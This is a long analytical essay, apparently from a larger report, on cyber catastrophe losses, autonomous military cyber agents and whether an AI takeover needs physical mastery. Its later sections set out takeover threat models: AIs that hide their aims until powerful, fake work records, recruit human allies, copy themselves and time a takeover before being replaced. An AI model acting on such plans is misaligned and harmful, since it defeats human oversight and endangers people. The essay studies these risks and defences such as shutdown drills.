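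Johansmeyer admits that many of his sources are poor. Published estimates for NotPetya range from $3 billion to $57 billion, and his figure for Change Healthcare is an early one that its owner's reported costs later exceeded. Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for 41% of his total. He chose figures for both that match those of Mi2g, a firm that critics accused of spreading fear about cyber risks. If those figures are too high, digital disasters have cost even less than he thinks, but the sharp fall in losses he finds since 2004 would be partly an illusion. The fall may be an illusion anyway, because he leaves out large losses from attacks on a single company. That rule would probably exclude the Jaguar attack, even though the attack disrupted about 5,000 other organisations.

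The biggest scares of 2026 were the intrusions at American water utilities and the October emergency over two PHP flaws. Both have so far caused much less known damage than the events in the table.

### How modellers build extreme scenarios

Insurers need to plan for disasters that haven't happened. In a 2023 scenario from Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, an attack on the global financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. In its 2015 scenario, a cyber attack blacks out the northeastern United States and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion.

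Researchers at the University of Cambridge helped build these scenarios. They start with a plausible attack, such as malware that destroys generators, and work out which businesses it would stop and for how long. They add the losses that spread to suppliers and customers, then use an economic model to compare total output with and without the attack:

loss = sum over five years of (output without the attack − output with it)

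The loss depends heavily on how quickly the economy recovers. World output is about $110 trillion a year. Suppose an attack cuts it by 1% in the first year, and the gap then shrinks to 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.2% over the next four years. The total loss is 3% of a year's output, or $3.3 trillion, which is close to the Lloyd's figure. If output recovered fully after the first year, the loss would be $1.1 trillion.

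The modellers must also decide how far the damage spreads. In the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (2014), hidden code in one supplier's software harms many of the world's largest companies at once. The centre used the real customers of the database company Oracle to show how many large firms depend on the same supplier.

Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, says Lloyd's $3.5 trillion scenario "strains credulity". Its cost is more than ten times that of all the cyber catastrophes he had counted by then over 25 years, and more than 80% of the cost of 23 years of natural disasters. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Lloyd's counts five years of lost global output, while many of his figures come from articles that don't explain what they include.

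A quiet record is also weak evidence against rare disasters. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through 27 years without one would be

0.99^27 ≈ 76%

With a 5% chance each year, it would be 25%. The record is therefore some evidence that extreme digital disasters aren't common, but almost no evidence that they can't happen. It also comes almost entirely from human attackers.

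### The case that cyber damage is reversible

Johansmeyer's explanation for the low losses is reversibility, meaning how easily people can undo the damage. The cost of a disaster is roughly

cost = loss per day × days until recovery + cost of repairs

A cyber attack can cause large losses per day, but recovery is usually quick and repairs are cheap. Once an engineer has written a fix or found a clean backup, copying it to a thousand machines costs little more than copying it to one. Repair crews have to fix physical damage piece by piece, often after clearing debris to reach it.

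His main example compares two blackouts. The power cut that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015 lasted at most six hours. Hurricane Ida in 2021 left about five times as many people (1.1 million in Louisiana) without power for more than a week, and destroyed more than 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers. A disaster that reaches more places does not necessarily do more damage. The WannaCry malware spread to around 150 countries in 2017 and cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian hit mainly Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion.

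War shows the same pattern. Johansmeyer (2023) estimated that cyber attacks would account for less than 1% of insured losses from the war in Ukraine, where physical damage could reach $127 billion. *How Reversibility Differentiates Cyber from Kinetic Warfare* (Johansmeyer, 2023) compares a missile strike on a Ukrainian wind farm with the 2021 ransomware attack that shut Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, which restarted within a week. Cyber weapons also lose their power quickly because victims can fix the flaws they exploit. Johansmeyer cites the political scientist Max Smeets, who contrasts them with Kalashnikov rifles from the early 1950s that can still kill people.

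Johansmeyer concludes that governments should spend more on recovering quickly and less on trying to prevent every attack. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many scholars describe past cyber effects as small and reversible, and that Russia's preference for conventional weapons in Ukraine partly supports this view.

These arguments are convincing about typical attacks but less so about how bad an attack could be, because luck helped limit the damage in some cases. In 2016, for example, a coding mistake spoiled an attempt to damage Ukraine's grid equipment.

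### What nobody can restore

Cyber attacks on hospitals have contributed to deaths. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one hospital later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, between 2016 and 2021. A study of British hospitals hit by WannaCry found no detectable rise in deaths, but the disruption lasted only about a week.

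In a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Bateman et al. argue that the danger is growing because medical care and transport now depend on networks, and many sectors rely on the same few products. A hospital that loses its records can work on paper, and it can send patients to nearby hospitals unless they have lost their records too.

Some equipment is also hard to replace. A large power transformer can take two years or more to arrive, so recovering from an attack that destroyed many of them would be more like rebuilding after a hurricane than restarting crashed computers.

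Data can be restored only if a good copy survives. NotPetya wiped nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to Maersk's network. One survived in Ghana because a power cut had happened to disconnect the office before the malware arrived. KNP, a 158-year-old British transport company, was less fortunate and collapsed after a ransomware attack in 2023. About 700 people lost their jobs.

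Backups cannot make stolen information secret again. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its personnel office, and those people cannot change their fingerprints. If the weights of a powerful AI model were stolen, they could not be made secret again either. Trust can also disappear quickly. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites, went bankrupt within weeks of admitting in 2011 that an intruder had issued fraudulent certificates in its name.

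Natural disasters and wars kill far more people and destroy far more machines, so these cases don't overturn Johansmeyer's comparison. But they show that the cost formula leaves out harm that continues after every computer is working again.

### When damage outruns repair

Reversing the damage takes skilled people, and there are only so many of them. Suppose that an attack damages 50,000 firms and specialists can repair 1,000 a week. The last firm waits 50 weeks and the average firm about 25. In general,

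total downtime = (damaged firms)^2 ÷ (2 × repairs per week)

| Damaged firms | Wait for the last repair | Total downtime | Loss at $100,000 per firm per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 weeks | 12,500 firm-weeks | $1.25 billion |
| 50,000 | 50 weeks | 1.25 million firm-weeks | $125 billion |

Ten times as many victims cause a hundred times as much loss, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from past attacks. Most of those attacks left enough experts free to help each victim.

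Both rows overstate the loss if repairers can choose whom to help first. If a tenth of the 50,000 firms account for 80% of the losses and specialists repair those firms first, the total falls from $125 billion to about $38 billion. Many victims also need no specialist. The CrowdStrike crash affected millions of computers, but the same simple fix worked on nearly all of them, so each company's own staff could apply it.

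AI could remove some of these advantages. When GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's test network, a typical run cost $168, so trying the same attack on 50,000 networks would cost $8.4 million. Far fewer attempts would succeed against real networks with alert defenders, but cost no longer limits an attacker to a few targets. An agent could also damage each network in a different way, so no single fix would work for all of them.

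Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can undo repairs. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94% of ransomware victims said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and more than half of those attempts succeeded. In 2015, attackers in Ukraine flooded power companies' call centres with calls and wiped computers that staff needed, so engineers drove to substations and closed circuit breakers by hand. If 50,000 firms were down and 1,000 could be repaired each week, recovery would take 50 weeks without further attacks. It would take 250 weeks if an AI attacker could break 800 repaired firms a week, and it would never finish if the attacker could break 1,000.

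The people repairing a system may also depend on it. In October 2021, Facebook accidentally cut its data centres off from the internet for about six hours, and the outage disabled the tools its engineers normally used to investigate. Companies that rely on AI for repairs could face the same problem if an attack disrupts their AI provider, or if the provider's model is the attacker.

AI could also speed up repairs. If agents allowed specialists to repair 3,000 firms a week, the 50,000 firms would wait at most 17 weeks. Lohn examined nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that AI's effects are too varied for a single answer about which side it helps.

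### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, AI helped both sides. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the two flaws back to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of it. PHP could mishandle its own data if it ran out of memory at the wrong moment. Nobody knew how to exploit this, and every fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team, which decides by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix. The foundation calls the delay a "structural failure".

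On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and a researcher at the security firm Calif independently reported the same underlying problem. The researcher, who was working in an OpenAI programme to secure open-source software, showed that an attacker could use it to run code on a server. The fix became the foundation's top priority but took another 71 days. Word of the flaws leaked on 20 October, and the foundation released the fixes the next day.

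Attackers tried to use the flaws immediately. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October. Many exploits were fake, and some others worked only in laboratory conditions, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). A common protection stopped many of them by shuffling where a program keeps its data in memory, so that an attacker has to guess. The security company VulnCheck found a way around this protection, so it only delays a skilled attacker.

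Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that one security firm had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese group used an AI-assisted attack to take full control of 25 servers and break into a network linked to the US government. The group had adapted its exploit to one type of firewall and combined it with a second flaw. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by the end of October. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, found that no site running WordPress, the most popular website software, had been compromised.

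The precautions were disruptive. Japanese banks went offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of break-ins, because the precautions may have helped keep it small.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

AI helped find the PHP flaws before any known attack used them, which is an advantage for defenders. But a flaw remains dangerous until users install a fix. The day after the PHP release, about 41 million internet-facing services were running affected versions and about 1 million were running a fixed one, according to Greig.

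Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in November 2026, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, but the true share may be higher because maintainers can fix a flaw without the ledger recording it. They may also have had little time to deal with recent reports.

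PHP's experience suggests why fixing vulnerabilities is slow. From July to mid-October, its security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to check and group reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. This caution is sensible because a bad change to PHP could break millions of websites, but it also means that better AI increases the number of reports without adding people to handle them. Someone disclosed another serious PHP flaw two days after the October release, and its fix was still on the way four weeks later, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

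Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because software like exploit_agent can infer the flaw from it. A backlog is therefore safer while it stays secret, but the PHP leak shows how easily it could get out.

### Autonomous cyberweapons

Dubber and Lazar (2025) make the most direct argument that a digital weapon could cause a catastrophe. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, they worry about a military AI that plans and carries out cyber attacks, escapes human control and copies itself across the internet.

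The argument has two steps. First, governments have reasons to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening these services puts pressure on an enemy. A small country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed or cut off. Second, competition could push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

Unlike a rogue drone, which runs out of fuel and ammunition, a rogue program can copy itself. It could also split a large model across machines in many countries and keep spares of each piece, so that if defenders shut down some of the machines, others could replace them. Defenders could never be sure they had removed every copy, so each repaired system might be attacked again.

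Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- **The agent would be too fragile.** They reply that network traffic follows published rules and comes with labels, so an agent doesn't have to interpret a messy physical scene. WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage with no ability to adapt. This is a good reply about causing damage, but a weaker one about surviving for months, because agents still struggle with hidden rules and defenders can set traps.
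- **A large model would be easy to spot.** They point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody noticed in time, and suggest that the agent would install itself only where there were idle chips. They concede that a model split across distant machines would run slowly, which would make it a worse attacker.
- **Governments could ban such weapons.** They reply that cyber weapons are cheap, deniable and hard to inspect, and that stolen code spreads. After a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, criminals and other governments used them.

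Events since 2025 have strengthened the claim that such an agent is possible. Dubber and Lazar considered independent decision-making the weakest part of the technology, and agents have since taken over whole test networks without help. The claim that it would be catastrophic is less secure. Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how many people such an agent would kill or how long services would be down. Persistence alone wouldn't make it catastrophic. Researchers were still finding the Conficker worm on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade after its 2008 release, long after it had stopped causing serious harm. Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, puts the cost of state-run cyber catastrophes at $40 billion over 26 years, though governments may have held back in ways a rogue agent wouldn't.

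Proposed defences include ways to run equipment by hand, separate networks for separate services, and paper or other offline copies of essential records. These would also work against human attackers, and wouldn't require finding every copy of the agent first.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

The two sides use very different thresholds for "catastrophe".

| Who | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Johansmeyer | At least $800 million in losses, spread across many victims |
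| James Lewis, a security scholar whom Johansmeyer cites | Mass effects, including casualties and destruction |
| Dubber and Lazar, following the judge Richard Posner | Enormous losses, often not only financial, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the lower end |

There have been 24 cyber catastrophes by Johansmeyer's threshold and none by Lewis's. Dubber and Lazar's threshold is a disaster on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, and no cyber incident on record comes close to that.

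A long blackout is probably the most likely way for an attack on computers to kill as many people as the tsunami. In February 2021, a winter storm left millions of Texan homes without power, many of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The tsunami killed more than 900 times as many people. But a much longer outage would be disproportionately deadly. Most people can get through three days without power, while three months without it would also mean failing water supplies, empty pharmacies and hospitals with no fuel for their generators.

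## Would a lasting AI takeover still require mastery of the physical world?

An AI takeover could last for years without the AI mastering the physical world, as long as people kept running its power stations and chip factories. An AI could outlive humanity only if it did that work itself, using robots or a substitute technology. A lack of physical skill therefore delays extinction much more than takeover, and gives little protection against a person who uses AI to seize power.

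### What an AI depends on

A months-long blackout would shut down the data centres that AI runs in once their generators ran out of fuel, so an AI that killed the people who run the grid would shut itself down. Its chips would also fail over time, and making new ones takes mines, chemical plants and factories whose machines few people know how to run. The skeptics' best argument against a lasting takeover is that an AI can copy its software in minutes but can't do the same with the physical infrastructure it depends on.

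Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and takes the risk of takeover seriously, has turned this dependence into a milestone that people can forecast. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AIs that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, factories and robots that sustain it. To keep running, the AIs would have to repair and replace that equipment. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and build data centres and power stations.

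Today's AIs are nowhere near able to survive without humans. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guessed that sustaining them takes tens of millions of people, and her opponent, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, agreed.

Some of what those people know isn't in any manual. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because workers in Taiwan know, for example, which settings stop one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that smarter AIs could work out the rest by trial and error. The Astra models used trial and error to get through an undocumented network, but a failed experiment on a chip-making machine costs far more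 than a failed command.

### Can intelligence make up for a lack of resources?

In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lee accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence, and thinks people who dismiss that possibility are too complacent, but he doubts the book's account of what would happen next. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Their best guess is that such an AI would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life.

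Lee finds this hard to reconcile with the book's own argument about training AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody, however clever, can predict in detail what evolution or AI training will produce. Lee argues that if living things are that complex, an AI would also have to test its designs in real experiments, which are slow and often fail. The writer Sarah Constantin no longer doubts that the AI industry will create real minds, but in *Rethinking AI* she still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

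Lee also points out that both players in chess start with the same pieces, while a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. The physicists who made the atomic bomb possible didn't end up ruling anyone, because only a state could supply the uranium and the factories. This shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. But those physicists weren't trying to take power, and they couldn't copy themselves or break into the army's computers.

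In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan (the critic of Moravec's paradox) and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that society should stop capable systems from acquiring it. They mostly propose familiar methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a preset limit, and giving each system only the access it needs.

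Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI on small jobs before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run anything that mattered. AI companies have since partly undermined this argument by continuing to release more capable agents after the Hugging Face hack, so misbehaviour on one job doesn't reliably keep AI away from bigger ones. An AI that behaved well until it had enough power would also pass every earlier test. They consider such deception an engineering problem, and expect better AI to make it easier to detect as well as to commit.

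Their analysis excludes military AI, so it doesn't address Cotra's scenario of armies that come to depend on AI.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, examines whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team considered only whether an AI could cause extinction and set aside whether it would try.

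| Means | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads can't reach everyone or irradiate all farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | Some communities would isolate themselves and survive | Couldn't rule it out |
| Gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide | An AI would have to hide production on an industrial scale | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear what AI would add |

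The team set a very high bar. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave

8.1 billion × 0.0001 = 810,000

survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore have to find and kill the survivors after society had collapsed. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report says the infrastructure that AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. It also notes that combining several methods would be more dangerous, and that survivors would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

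RAND concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers

Deceiving people is a social skill, and an AI can often control a plant through a network. Only the last item clearly requires the AI itself to be physically competent, and it is the one today's AI is furthest from having.

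The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on threats to humanity, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or 0.013% of the Dutch population. An AI that had taken control could bring about extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

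RAND deliberately asked a narrower question, so this mostly addresses a different subject rather than refuting RAND. The Dutch example also leaves out the important fact that a German army was already in the country. Such a small number of deaths was enough because everyone could see what would follow if the Dutch kept fighting. An AI would need an equally believable threat.

### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

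Karnofsky's case for such a threat starts with numbers. On Cold Takes, he assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do remotely, and that costs much more to train than to run. The computers that trained it could then run a great many copies:

copies = training computation ÷ (computation per copy per second × seconds in a year)

For illustration, suppose training takes 10^30 operations and each copy needs 10^14 a second. The same computers could run

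10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

copies for a year. Karnofsky gets several hundred million, which is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies on each one.

He expects people to do most of the work of making AIs powerful, because it is profitable. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well while companies and armies give them more to do, like rebels who wait until they see a real chance of winning. He grants that people could still attack the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and build equipment. Human allies could buy it in their own names, or the AIs could fake their work records and use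 a company's servers. Once the headquarters was dangerous enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with some small countries.

The headquarters has factories, robots and weapons, so the plan works only if Karnofsky's AIs understand the physical world about as well as human experts do. Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs cooperate against people, and sets aside the question of why they would.

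The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly better than the smartest people, with rivals catching up within months. People could then ask other AIs for help, just as anyone can match a chess program by running a copy of it. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between AIs doesn't help if they side with each other. The agents that reused each other's accounts in AISI's tests provide a little evidence of cooperation, but they were working on the same challenge, which is very different from rival companies' models conspiring together.

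### Coups that use AI

A country's soldiers already have the physical skills for a coup, such as driving tanks and surrounding a parliament, so the plotter's problem is getting them to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that rulers have always needed other people's cooperation, and that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. A leader could replace staff with AIs loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, which would then build the same loyalties into their successors. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it for hacking, propaganda and planning.

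Forethought is most worried about coups by armies that have replaced soldiers with autonomous robots and drones. Those coups would depend on AI with great physical skill, so LeCun's objection applies to them, at least until somebody builds the robots. But a plotter wouldn't need a fully automated army, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

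Forethought also describes coups without military AI, in which an AI helps a leader with strategy, propaganda and finding gaps in constitutional safeguards while human soldiers and officials carry out the orders. The physical-competence objection doesn't apply to this kind of coup. But soldiers and officials can refuse, as Soviet troops did in 1991, and even attempted coups are rare in mature democracies.

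A successful coup led by a person isn't an AI takeover in the strict sense, but it could become one. Forethought notes that a plotter might unknowingly use AIs with aims of their own, which would let the coup succeed and then take power themselves. Even if the AIs stayed loyal, they could help a dictator stay in power indefinitely by replacing the supporters he would otherwise have to keep happy. AIs could do the work of censors and informers with only digital skills, but they would need robots to replace guards and engineers.

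### Would people keep the power on?

Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Lee partly agrees. He can imagine an AI running a whole society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as they're told, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people the AI would need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, because someone has to climb the telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine gets stuck. Even if robots did 99% of each job, he argues, the last 1% would need people all over the world.

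The number matters because an AI that needs few people can be choosy about whom it recruits. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If one in a thousand would knowingly work for an AI that had seized power, it would have

3.6 billion ÷ 1,000 = 3.6 million

helpers. That is far short of the tens of millions in Cotra's guess about today, and many would have the wrong skills or live in the wrong place. If the AI needed only 3,600 people, one willing worker in a million would be enough. As Cotra points out, a small number of people is also much easier to coerce.

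Most workers might not have to make a choice. Under the German occupation, Dutch officials and railway workers kept doing their jobs for years, partly because refusing was dangerous and daily life depended on the work. In September 1944, about 30,000 railway workers went on strike. The Germans used their own staff to run the trains they needed most and temporarily blocked food shipments, which contributed to a famine that killed around 20,000 people.

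An AI without robots would have no staff of its own to bring in, so a strike would hurt it more. But if it controlled the supply of food or electricity, it could threaten strikers in the same way. The occupation ended only because foreign armies defeated Germany, and an AI that had taken over every country would face no foreign armies.

People may not realise there is anything to strike against. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, argues in *Takeover Not Required* that people will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically" and then miss any brief chance to take them back. An AI in that position would have good reason to keep people alive and working. In *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one participant expects that an AI's cheapest and quickest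 route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

### How fast could robots replace the workers?

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

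Lee expects that going from a good humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take another 10 to 20 years. His main reason is his experience with Starship's small delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where they carried lunch to students. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company is now much bigger, but its robots still aren't common, apparently because maintenance takes labour and profits are thin.

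Simple arithmetic supports that range. Suppose factories build 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year:

robots built after n years = 10,000 × (2^n − 1)

The total passes one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. If output doubled every six months, reaching 100 million would take about seven years. These figures hold only if the robots last. If each one broke beyond repair after a week, building a working fleet of 100 million would take about 20 years, and factories would by then be making more than five billion robots a year. Lee is therefore right to care about repairs as much as production.

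Cotra thinks software holds humanoid robots back more than their bodies do. If so, one better model could make every existing robot useful at once. Figure's robots still fail at almost half their chores in unfamiliar homes, which could be because of their software or their bodies. Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and heals when it is cut.

They also disagree about whether the economy will ever be fully automated. Lee expects companies to find it cheaper to pair specialised machines with a person who carries parts and makes repairs, which would automate 95% to 99% of the work and leave people essential. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the rest. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run now and would cost less than $1 an hour after mass production. At that price, companies would have a strong reason to replace the remaining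 workers too.

AIs might also be able to sustain a takeover without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks that superintelligent AIs might direct people and machines to develop tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built anything like these devices, so any forecast rests on little evidence.

### Could people switch it off in time?

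As long as an AI depends on data centres that people run, those people can cut the power. They would have to notice the danger, agree on what to do and be willing to accept the harm a shutdown would cause. That harm will grow as hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on AI, because switching it off would then be a disaster in itself. Shutting down an AI that had spread to many countries, like the military agent that Dubber and Lazar describe, would also require many governments to act together.

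Time is on people's side in one respect. An AI that waits for better robots risks losing its chance, because its developers may retrain it or replace it with a newer model. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this could push an AI to attempt a takeover before it is ready. Suppose that there is a 30% chance each year that developers replace or catch an AI with hostile plans. The chance that it survives two years is

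0.7^2 = 49%

and the chance that it survives ten years is

0.7^10 ≈ 3%

An AI that needs robots before it can act is therefore much easier to stop than one that can rely on people. Failed early attempts would also warn everyone else. But the calculation assumes each new model starts afresh. If an AI could pass its aims on to its successors, as Anthropic fears, replacing it would achieve nothing. Karnofsky also doubts that warnings would be enough, since revolutions usually have warning signs and still catch governments unprepared.

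### Takeover, extinction and lesser losses

An AI's lack of physical skill protects people from some outcomes much more than others.

| Outcome | Who does the physical work | How much the AI's lack of physical skill protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction that the AI survives | The AI | Blocks it until the AI is self-sufficient |
| Extinction that ends the AI too | People or existing machines, at least at first | Makes it hard to finish, because isolated groups would survive |
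| Takeover in which people keep working | People under the AI's control | Delays it if enough people refuse |
| Coup by a person using AI | Soldiers and officials | Very little at first, though the regime would still need human workers |
| Gradual loss of control | People who have handed over the decisions | Not at all |

An AI that cared about its own future would have good reason not to kill the people it relied on. An AI that doesn't care whether it survives, or a person using one as a weapon, would not have that reason, so those cases depend on RAND's arguments about isolated survivors.

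Gradual loss of control can be permanent even if nobody dies and no AI plans anything. *Control Inversion*, a paper by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI will increasingly absorb power as it becomes more capable and autonomous, rather than giving power to its users as a tool does (summarised in Clark 2025, *Import AI 435*). If people hand over one decision after another, they could end up unable to take them back. Narayanan and Kapoor consider slow harms such as inequality, surveillance and the erosion of democracy more important than a sudden takeover, but think they are unlikely to end humanity.

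### What would change a fair-minded person's mind?

The most useful number would be how many people it takes to keep AI running. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations to chip factories, and count the people and robots in each part. A steady fall from tens of millions of people towards a few thousand would be strong evidence for her view. If the number barely changed for several years while AI kept improving at digital work, Lee's forecast would look much more plausible.

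Lee says he would change his mind if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots grew rapidly, even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced rapidly but few humanoids were in use, he would take that as a sign that people will stay essential. Cotra would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which an industry could produce something, however slowly, with no people. Farming has not reached it, because even with today's machines, output would fall to zero without human workers. If chip factories, mines and power stations could keep running without people, even poorly, that would settle most of the argument about whether AI needs humans.

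Whether AIs could take control before becoming self-sufficient depends less on robots than on whether armies let one person, or a single company's AI, command large numbers of weapons, and whether anyone can still overrule the system. Persuasion also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not become meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments on opinions, petitions and small donations don't settle this, because they asked so little of people. If AIs could reliably get people to take serious risks for them, there would be much less reason to hope that workers would refuse.

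Realistic shutdown drills would also be informative. A government could ask a company to switch off its main model without warning and measure how long that took, what broke, and whether any copies kept running. People who fear takeover should be reassured if shutdowns were quick and clean year after year and rival companies' models helped catch models that misbehaved. If officials had to call off a drill because too many services had failed, that would be a bad sign, even if robots still struggled with simple physical tasks.
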